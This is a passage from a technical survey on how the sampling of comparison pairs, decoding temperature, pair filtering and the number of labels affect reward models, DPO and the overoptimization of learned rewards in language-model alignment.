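The label-noise scale s can also change the order of the fitted rewards when there is more than one kind of labeler. With a single kind, it only rescales them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, where raising s from 1 to 2 reverses the fitted order of two responses. At s = 1, raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% also reverses that order. The example is unusually sensitive because the two responses are almost tied in direct comparison, at 50.2% to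 49.8%.

This problem can also arise even when labelers share the same values, if they notice some differences more easily than others (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). For example, a flaw in C might be obvious next to B and hard to spot next to A. Xing's three-item example has nearly the same pattern of win rates as the one above, and the fit again puts B first, although A is better and wins both of its comparisons.

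### How far real preferences depart from the model

A Bradley-Terry reward fits exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero. In the three-response example, they sum to 2.2. Xing tests the model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. For 32 models and 15,001 votes, the part of the log-odds that no reward function can represent was 4.2% of the total, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result.

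The misfit was small. After a rough correction for noise, the best-fitting scores lost about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, while uniform sampling in the three-response example loses about 0.07 bits, roughly 50 times as much. This is somewhat reassuring, but Xing's test compared whole language models, whose results average over many prompts. Preferences between individual responses to one prompt could fit less well.

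Language model preferences show clearer departures. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the rate at which A beats C is at least the larger of the other two rates. In the three-response example, A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time.

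Every model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores satisfies this condition, so replacing the logistic function with another curve can't explain a violation. Chawla and colleagues found more violations than such noise would produce in nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained when they held prompt wording and presentation order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B produced a cycle when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

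A mixture of several Bradley-Terry models often predicted the choices better than a single one. In 8 of the 28 combinations, however, the mixture effectively used only one ordering, so it doesn't explain every violation. When developers use language models as labelers, a reward model fitted to those labels may depend on the sampled responses even without any disagreement between people.

There is less evidence on how much fitted rewards change. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for three political groups from a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Shifting a fifth of the probability between options, starting from uniform sampling (a total variation distance of 0.2), changed which answer had the highest Borda count. They chose this question as an illustration but report similar discrepancies in other surveys.

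The language-model experiments on sampling sharper and flatter pairs could not show this effect, because their simulated labelers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

### Sampling near the intended policy, or reweighting

A developer who knows roughly what the policy will produce can sample responses for comparison from a similar distribution. The fitted reward then ranks each response by how often it beats the policy's likely outputs. In the example, any sampling temperature below 2.47 gives the order that matters for a policy that rarely produces C.

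But the reward becomes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the developer labels reference samples, fits a reward and tilts the reference by it at β = 1. B is then the most common response, but C's share has fallen to 14%, so a new fit to samples from this policy would put A first. Munos and colleagues argue that reward models therefore need to be completely relearned after each round. If the developer instead pools old and new labels without weights, as Zhao and colleagues do in their two-stage method, the fitted reward depends on the proportions of the two sources.

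Reweighting can imitate another sampling distribution without new labels. The developer multiplies each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by the density ratios of its two responses, where each ratio is the response's density under the target distribution divided by its density under the sampling distribution. With unlimited labels, weighted reference samples would give the same fit as samples drawn at any chosen temperature. The weights change which reward function is fitted here, whereas they only add variance when the model is correct, as in the quadratic example. The developer still has to choose the target distribution, and the product of the two density ratios usually varies more than either ratio alone.

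Near-duplicate responses change the sampling distribution by accident. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) corrects for this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so near-duplicates divide one weight between them. In a test on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of labeler, adding near-duplicates without the weights changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weights, the average scores stayed roughly the same.

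The method needs a measure of distance between responses and a definition of the space they occupy. It also gives every region of that space equal weight, including regions the policy will rarely sample. In the three-response example, equal weights would put B first at every sampling temperature, which would be the wrong order for a policy at a low temperature.

### Using a richer class of rewards

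Sometimes a reward function fits the preferences, but the available class is too small to contain it, as with DPO when the policy cannot express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the result then depends on how often the data compare each pair of responses.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that makes the middle response more likely and the best response less likely as it increases. If most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO raises the parameter to match how often the middle response wins. The policy then prefers the middle response to the best one, and its average reward falls below that of the starting policy. By direct calculation, this happens once comparisons between the middle and worst responses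 exceed about 65% of the data, if the other two kinds of pair are equally common.

Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the DPO loss so that the fitted reward can include parts the policy can't express. They report that the resulting method, AuxDPO, matched held-out human preferences better than DPO on language-model tasks.

A larger class of reward functions does not help in the A, B, C example, because each response there already has its own unrestricted score. Separate rewards for different groups of labelers could fit the choices, but the developer would need to know more than which response won each comparison. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the population's average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with two labelers, two responses and unlimited data. A 60% win rate for A could come from two labelers who both prefer A by 0.41, or from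 one who prefers A by 10 and another who prefers B by 1.39. The average preference for A in the second case is 4.3.

Shirali and colleagues find that pairing each comparison with another from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. For full recovery, such a direct method needs feedback from every type of user on each comparison, and their loss function then uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They conclude that using the labels efficiently requires separate reward models, which take more compute to train and more space to store.

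### Learning the preference function itself

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for each pair is the first response's true win rate, however often the pair appears in the data. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the A, B, C example, without a KL penalty, that policy always answers A, whatever the sampling temperature.

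*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) supports this with a worst-case analysis of populations with mixed preferences. It measures the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy. For Nash learning, the bound on this ratio holds for every distribution of comparison pairs. For RLHF and DPO, the ratio can grow exponentially as labelers' choices become less noisy, or even be unbounded, depending on how the developer samples pairs.

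Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the independence from sampling holds only in the ideal case. With finite data or an approximate model, predictions are still less accurate for pairs that rarely appear. An unrestricted preference model also needs labels for A against C, whereas a reward model can predict that preference from their comparisons with B.

In a test on text summarization, a large language model preferred the best Nash variant to an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, but some other variants lost to the baseline. Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches are difficult to compare fairly. The test compared only the final policies, so it gives little evidence about sensitivity to sampling.

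A preference model would also reproduce any lapses of attention in the labels. Xing shows that win rates alone cannot distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that labelers failed to notice, and suggests also recording response times. In a visual task with 25 participants, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the options were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

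An accurate preference function also doesn't determine whose preferences should count. Always answering A satisfies the 60% of labelers who rank it first, but the other 40% rank it last. A developer might reasonably prefer B because no labeler ranks it last.

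## Decoding temperature when language models generate the responses to be compared

Most developers who collect comparisons set the decoding temperature T and never set the tilt temperature β that appears throughout the theory. Like β, T changes which responses labelers see, so it can change the fitted reward.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole responses

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Decoding at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1/2 the model squares the probabilities, which favors likely tokens more strongly. At T = 2 it takes their square roots, which makes the probabilities more even.

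Applying temperature to whole responses gives a different distribution from applying it to each token. Suppose a model can produce three responses, a1, a2 and b, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and that a1 and a2 begin with the same token. (The figures in this example and the next are original calculations.) Squaring the response probabilities gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so b gets 0.16/0.34, or 47%. A model that writes token by token first chooses between the first token of a1 and a2, with probability 0.6, and the first token of b, with probability 0.4. Squaring those gives 0.36 and 0.16, so b gets 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

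| T | Share of b, tempering whole responses | Share of b, tempering each token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 47% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 61% | 16% |
| near 0 | near 100% | near 0% |

Response b is the most likely response but starts with the less likely token, so lowering T makes b more likely when temperature is applied to whole responses and less likely when it is applied token by token. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a language model repeatedly chose between Pampers and competing products, and at temperatures below 1 it picked the dominant option too often. The paper attributes this to the effect of T on the first token, which then shapes all the later ones.

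Neither kind of tempering takes account of reward. The responses a1 and a2 stay equally likely at every T, even if a1 is far better. If a1's reward is one unit above that of the other two responses, tilting by reward at β = 0.5 raises its probability from 30% to 76%. Tempering whole responses is equivalent to tilting by their log-probability instead of their reward, with β = T/(1 − T). It therefore favors good responses only to the extent that the model already gives them high probability.

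*MATO* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards a user's mix of objectives while it generates a response. The method's average surrogate reward fell slightly, from 0.331 at T = 0, where decoding has no randomness, to 0.298 at T = 1, where the model samples from its own probabilities.

The decoding temperature T has a much larger effect on variety. For example, at each position in a 100-token response, the model might have a preferred token with probability 90% and one alternative with probability 10%.

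| T | Average number of less likely tokens | Chance that two responses are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19 | practically zero |
| 1 | 10 | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 97% |

At T = 0.25, a labeler would nearly always be comparing two identical responses. At T = 1.5, the two responses in every pair differ, but each contains about twice as many unlikely tokens as at T = 1, and some of these will be mistakes. Real models are less regular than this, and a single odd token early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

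### Adding reward back through rejection sampling

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tilts the distribution of outputs towards low reward to find bad ones. It notes that exact sampling from a tilted distribution is generally intractable. Developers therefore have to approximate it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, do this by generating ordinary responses and discarding many of them. They first train a ranking model on human comparisons and derive a reward r from it. For each prompt they generate 64 candidates from the starting model and accept a candidate with probability

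exp((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. They keep 8 distinct responses, let the ranking model label pairs of them, and train the policy on those pairs.

The first example in the introduction, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, shows why this works. Ignoring the rule against duplicates, the sampler at β = 0.5 accepts every C, 14% of the Bs and 2% of the As. C makes up 10% of the candidates but 66% of the accepted responses, which is exactly its share of the tilted distribution. But the sampler also rejects 85% of what the model generates, compared with about half at β = 2.

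When β is close to zero, the sampler keeps only the top-scoring candidates, much as best-of-N does. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of how much the developer trusts the reward model. They choose it by validation and usually set it to 0.5.

The recipe also samples its 64 candidates from the starting model at a decoding temperature of T = 0.7, with each token restricted to the 40 most likely. The accepted responses therefore approximate a tilt of this narrower distribution rather than the model's own. In the 100-token example, lowering T from 1 to 0.7 makes a response with ten less likely tokens about 12,000 times less probable relative to the most likely response. At β = 0.5, its reward would have to be 4.7 higher to offset this. A good response that needs a token outside the top 40 is never sampled, so it can't be accepted at any value of β.

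The loss that trains the policy uses a separate setting, γ = 0.05, in place of β. With the logistic loss, a perfect fit would give the starting model tilted at temperature 0.05, so the comparisons come from a distribution whose tilt temperature is ten times the policy's. The best sampling temperature in the quadratic example was also above the policy's, but by much less.

Liu and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed DPO trained on the original human comparisons, according to automatic judges and human raters. But the same ranking model both chooses the responses and labels them, so the new data will contain its mistakes. The model agreed with held-out human preferences 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on assistant dialogues.

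### Drawing more responses at a fixed temperature

Generating more responses also produces more unusual ones, without making each response more random as raising T does. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept T at 0.8 and varied the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, with one test at 400. They scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model, then used DPO to train a policy on one pair per prompt. They used four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

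The conventional choice is to pair the best response with the worst. Policies trained this way from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were tested on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The rate at which a judge preferred the policy's answers to a baseline's, adjusted for length, rose from 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt and picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These give 21 possible pairs. Using 200 responses per prompt, they trained a separate policy on each kind of pair for each of the four models, 84 policies in all. Pairing the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean worked best in most cases. The table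 shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 400 responses per prompt. Before training, the model's win rate was 23.8%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| Highest | 2 deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| Highest | At the mean | 48.2% |
| Highest | 2 deviations above the mean | 28.4% |
| 2 deviations above the mean | 2 deviations below the mean | 50.7% |
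| 2 deviations above the mean | Lowest | 39.4% |
| 2 deviations above the mean | 1 deviation above the mean | 35.2% |

The policy learned little from pairs of two good responses. The lowest-scoring response was a poor choice for any pair, but using the highest-scoring one did no harm.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The gap between the highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores grows roughly in proportion to √(log n). They argue that the loss flattens when the gap is wide and so provides little signal. The highest-lowest pairs did produce the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked.

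The explanation seems incomplete. DPO's loss depends on the policy's implied rewards, not on the scorer's, so every pair has the same loss at the start of training, however far apart its scores are. The size of the gap also can't fully explain the results. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 400 averages about 3 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest about 3 below. The gap is therefore about 5 deviations both when the highest is paired with a response 2 deviations below the mean and when the lowest is paired with a response 2 deviations above it. Training on the first kind of pair reached 49.1%, and training on the second reached 39.4%.

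A likelier cause is the lowest-scoring response itself. The worst of 400 attempts may be broken in some obvious way, such as stopping halfway, and learning to avoid it would teach the policy nothing about its usual mistakes. Real scores may also have a longer tail at the bottom than a normal distribution, which would make the lowest score more extreme than this calculation assumes. The paper doesn't test either possibility directly.

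For practical use, they recommend pairing the highest-scoring of all n responses with the lowest-scoring of only 5. With this pairing, performance rose with n for all four models, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200 responses. They call the lowest of 5 a proxy for the response 2 standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 below. The rule probably works because the low response's exact position matters little as long as the developer avoids the extreme.

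Using 400 responses instead of 5 raised the win rate from 45.2% to 49.1%, a modest improvement for 80 times as many responses. The paper cites an earlier DPO run by another group that reached 48.2% with only 5.

These results are about policies, and the harm may be specific to DPO, since West-of-N trained a reward model on best-versus-worst pairs and found no decline up to 64 samples. The experiment also kept T fixed, so it can't show whether the same rule would hold at another temperature, where the scores would have a different spread.

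### Reward models make more mistakes on more varied answers

In *Rewarding Curse*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did vary T, but for the responses that a trained reward model judged, not for its training data. Their main test used 500 competition math problems. Two language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, generated several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote over the final answers and recorded how often at least one solution was correct.

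As the sampling temperature T rose, the reward model's picks became less accurate for both language models. Majority-vote accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct solution held steady until T exceeded about 0.9. Raising T therefore made correct solutions harder for the reward model to recognize before it made them rarer.

They trace this to the wrong answers. Across 16 solutions to each of 200 problems, the wrong answers became more varied as T increased. On the vast majority of problems, the answer given by the highest-scoring wrong solution appeared fewer than five times. They suggest that reward models are trained on a limited set of pairs, which rarely include such unusual mistakes.

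Some of this pattern would appear even if the reward model did not particularly favor rare answers. Qwen2.5-3B solved 163 of the 500 problems at least nine times out of ten, and on those problems every wrong answer is rare. A greater variety of wrong answers also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. If each distinct wrong answer independently has a 5% chance of scoring above the correct one, the reward model picks a wrong answer about 10% of the time when there are two and about 40% of the time when there are ten. Variety harms a majority vote less, because it splits the wrong votes among more answers.

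Results by difficulty still suggest that the weakness is real. With 128 solutions per problem, the majority vote was right on 98.8% of the easiest problems. A reward model that scores each step of a solution was right on only 88.3%, so it regularly preferred one of the few wrong solutions to many correct ones. On the hardest problems, the reward model raised accuracy from 5.3% to 21.8%, because the majority is usually wrong on them.

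Small differences in accuracy between temperatures may be due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated one of their best-of-N tests five times with the same settings, accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. A steady decline across two language models is harder to explain by chance.

If their explanation is correct, drawing training pairs at a higher T should help, because the pairs would then include more of the rare mistakes. They leave the effect of training data to future work.

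### Keeping only the pairs with large differences

A developer can also choose which pairs to use after generating or collecting them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for discarding pairs whose responses have similar rewards. This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that the outcome of a close comparison is the most sensitive to a change in reward.

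Their argument starts from the fact that most datasets contain one label per pair. The usual loss treats that label as certain, although another labeler might have disagreed. They compare it with an ideal loss that weights both outcomes by their true probabilities, and find that the mean squared difference between the two is

(variance of p + (1 − average p)²) × average of Δ²,

where p is the probability that the better response wins and Δ is the reward gap. Large gaps bring p close to 1, and consistent gaps reduce its variance, so both shrink the first factor.

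But large gaps also increase the second factor, and the formula multiplies two averages as if p and Δ were unrelated, even though the gap determines p in the Bradley-Terry model. The squared difference for a single pair is (Δ × (1 − p))², which is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.078 when the gap is about 1.3, and falls to 0.005 at a gap of 4. By this measure, near-ties are among the best pairs to keep. Labels that follow p give the ideal loss on average, so the difference is noise, not bias.

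The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from Anthropic HH, used it to estimate the gap in every pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the widest gaps. They optimized a policy against each reward model, and GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the dataset's human-preferred responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won, with results from the best-performing subset size in each case.

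| Starting model and method | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B, RLHF | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, RLHF | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 60% |

Choosing the best of several subset sizes inflates the results, and for Mistral even a random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points. But the subset with the widest gaps still beat a random subset by 6 to 11 points in every row.

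If labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, discarding them could not make the estimate more precise, because every comparison adds some information. The gain must have another cause, possibly bad labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. Its judgement agreed with the original label 83% of the time among the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than 50% of the time among the fifth with the narrowest. When they trained only on the narrowest pairs, the reward models ranked fewer than half of the test pairs correctly, so these labels are worse than the random errors that the theory allows for.

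The scale of the fitted reward is another possible explanation for the higher win rate. The reward models trained on filtered data ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as the others, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model gives to the preferred response. This measure rises whenever the fitted reward gaps get wider. Wider gaps also move the policy further from the reference, as a larger N does in best-of-N data, and this stronger optimization may account for part of the higher win rate. A developer could check by rescaling the two reward models to the same average gap before training the policies.

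Filtering therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the value of close comparisons. It raised the average estimated gap from between 1.1 and 1.3 to about 2, which is still below 2.4, the most informative gap for a reward with a single feature. Results were best when they kept around 50% to 60% of the pairs and got worse when they kept too few, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. A close pair is worth labeling when the two responses differ in substance and the labelers are careful, but many close pairs in a public dataset probably don't meet both conditions.

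### What developers do, and a missing experiment

Developers have long used T to get more varied pairs. When Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it drew the two responses from different versions of the model and also varied the temperature. A different model can separate responses that T cannot, such as a1 and a2 in the example above, because it may give them different probabilities. But a developer who changes both the model and T at once can't tell which change improved the data.

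Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.8. In the 100-token example, temperatures in this range make identical pairs very rare and produce about half as many unlikely tokens as T = 1. These settings are reasonable, but neither group presents an experiment that tests them.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) offers a way to get variety with fewer random mistakes. The model first samples an intent and then writes the response, with a separate temperature for each stage. In a test with DPO, using a higher temperature for the intent than for the response gave a higher reward at the same level of diversity, by more than 25% at some levels. On another benchmark, separate temperatures made no difference. The approach suits preference data in principle, since two responses with different intents differ in substance, but the DPO test too measured the policy, not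 a reward model.

There seems to be no published comparison of reward models trained on responses drawn at different values of T. *IRPM* (2026) reports a related experiment on generative reward models, which write out their scores as text. The temperature there appears to control how the reward model samples its own scores, not which responses it learns from. At a low temperature, the samples were too similar to be informative, and at a high temperature, the scores were noisier and training was less stable.

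A developer could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by generating pairs for the same prompts at several temperatures, collecting the same number of labels for each, and fitting one reward model per temperature. Testing the reward models on a common set of pairs would show which data are most informative in general. It would be more useful to optimize a policy against each reward model and have people judge the outputs. The developer would also need to record the average reward and typical gap for each set of pairs, because T changes both, and the gap can be adjusted in other ways, such as filtering the pairs.

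## How hard a learned reward can be optimized for a given number of comparisons

After fitting a reward model, a developer must choose how hard to optimize a policy against it. Lowering the tilt temperature β, or raising N in best-of-N, raises the reward model's score for the policy's responses. The true reward usually rises too at first, but it can then level off or fall as the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this decline overoptimization, and it starts later when the reward model is trained on more comparisons.

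### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without human labelers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true, or "gold", reward. It labeled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized each proxy and tracked the gold reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold reward followed

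best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and its height is a²/(4b). The KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then checked it in an experiment that went up to 60,000.

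Random error alone need not cause the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each unit of proxy reward gained by selection brings half a unit of gold reward, so the policy keeps improving however far the optimization goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

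More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons worked much better than four passes over the original set, which did no better than a single pass. The experiments yielded no simple formula for the effect of data size, so a developer can't use them to work out how far to optimize with a given number of labels.

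Methods without a separate reward model show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward.

### A ceiling that depends on the number of comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit that involves both the number of comparisons, M, and the KL budget, K, which is the largest KL divergence the policy may have from the reference. They treat optimization as a problem of selection. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs to compare without knowing anything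 about their rewards. The policy then sees the labels and the prompt and picks a suitable response. Its gain, the average true reward above μ, is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two limits separately. The limit from K uses a general inequality: for any distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P, Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let Q describe the reference policy and P the trained one, and let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some positive t. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the average of e^f under Q is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

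t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This explains the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM independent normal draws, which on average exceeds μ by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

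This second argument does not depend on the content of the labels, so the ceiling would be the same even if every comparison revealed the exact rewards of both responses. The ceiling depends on how many responses the developer has examined, so it differs from the variance of the fit, which more accurate labels would reduce.

To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses. With error-free labels, these comparisons reveal the set's full ranking. A policy with budget K then draws up to e^K of the suitable responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. When K is large, the policy's gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of about √2, because log √M is half of log M.

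With noisy labels, they rank responses by their share of wins and prove that the loss from ranking mistakes vanishes as M grows. Their bound on this loss is too loose to show whether the pattern should appear with noisy labels at realistic sample sizes. When the label-noise scale s equals σ, the bound is about 32,000σ at 300,000 comparisons and falls below σ only at around 10^70 comparisons (original calculations).

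The model also explains a plateau in true reward better than a decline. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given all the labels. A policy that optimizes this proxy never gets worse when its KL budget increases, because it can leave the extra budget unused. A decline requires a proxy that is systematically wrong, such as the one that keeps rewarding length.

### Testing the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter reward model

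Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 training prompts, they drew 600 responses from a fixed language model at decoding temperature T = 1 and divided them into 300 pairs. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

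They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and optimized every proxy by best-of-N or by reweighting the responses in proportion to exp(proxy reward/β). For each M, they recorded the highest average true reward at any N or β. They fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √(log M), log M, √M or M. The table gives the share of variation that each fit explains (R²) for some of the settings.

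| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Error-free | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

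The peak clearly grows much more slowly than √M. The evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test could not distinguish the two, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. They are hard to distinguish because, over this range, a straight line in log M explains about 99.8% of the variation in √(log M). For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, the tests favored √(log M).

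The noisy labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the error-free labels. If reward gaps are normally distributed, two labelers with this much noise would agree only about 58% of the time, compared with the 68% and 72% that Korbak and colleagues reported for human labelers. The slow growth in M therefore persists with labels noisier than human ones, at least when the errors are random.

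The experiment supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. In the theory, a policy gains nothing from a response that nobody has compared, but all the prompts in the test were new, so nobody had compared any of the responses. The proxies must have learned features that good responses share, which the theory excludes by assuming that rewards are independent. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but the independence assumption still matters. In the quadratic example, enough labels determine the three coefficients and therefore the reward of every input, so the number of inputs examined does not limit the gain from optimization.

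The limit on N also complicates the interpretation, because choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 8.0 nats, while log M reaches 12.6 at 300,000 comparisons. If every comparison were relevant to each prompt and the ceiling were exact, the KL limit would stop the peak from rising beyond about 1,500 comparisons. The peak kept rising, so either only a small share of the comparisons was relevant or the achievable gain was well below the ceiling.

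### From a KL budget to a temperature

Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K misses some of the achievable gain, and a larger K risks overoptimization. Their fits concern the peak's height rather than its location, so they don't directly test this advice.

For normally distributed rewards, a KL budget converts easily to a tilt temperature. (The conversion and the table below are original calculations.) Tilting at β raises the mean reward by σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference in means divided by twice that variance, so

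K = σ²/(2β²), or β = σ/√(2K).

The gain is then σ√(2K), which equals the upper bound from the first half of the proof, so no policy with the same divergence can gain more. Setting K = log(pM) gives the following temperatures.

| Comparisons | β if all are relevant to the prompt | β if 1% are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.28σ | 0.53σ |
| 10,000 | 0.23σ | 0.33σ |
| 300,000 | 0.20σ | 0.25σ |

If all the comparisons are relevant, collecting 500 times as many lowers the temperature by only 29%. Within this range, collecting ten times as many lowers it by 10% to 14%. In Higuchi and colleagues' bounds, a tenfold increase reduced the lowest admissible temperature by about a third. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, but both imply that a developer needs many more labels to justify a much lower temperature.

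σ should be the standard deviation of the fitted reward across the reference policy's responses to a prompt, because that is the reward that tilts the policy. Real rewards are not exactly normal. In all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution of scores had a longer tail at the low end than at the high end. If the fitted rewards have the same shape, a given β would move the policy less far than the formula predicts.

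The conversion suits best-of-N and reweighting better than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step, so the divergence builds up quickly. Stopping a reinforcement-learning run at log M nats could therefore be much too early. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

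### Comparing responses that already have high rewards

The ceiling assumes that the developer chooses pairs without any knowledge of their rewards. Drawing pairs from a tilted distribution violates this assumption. Suppose an accurate earlier score tilts the sampling at β = σ/2. The compared responses then have an average reward 2σ above the reference average, which raises the limit for 600 comparisons, all relevant to the prompt, from about 3.8σ to 5.8σ. Without tilting, reaching the same limit would require about 8 million comparisons (original calculation).

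The KL budget still limits the gain, because this limit holds regardless of what information about the rewards is available to the policy. A gain of 5.8σ requires a divergence of at least 16.6 nats. The earlier score also needs a source, and the benefit is smaller if that score is inaccurate.

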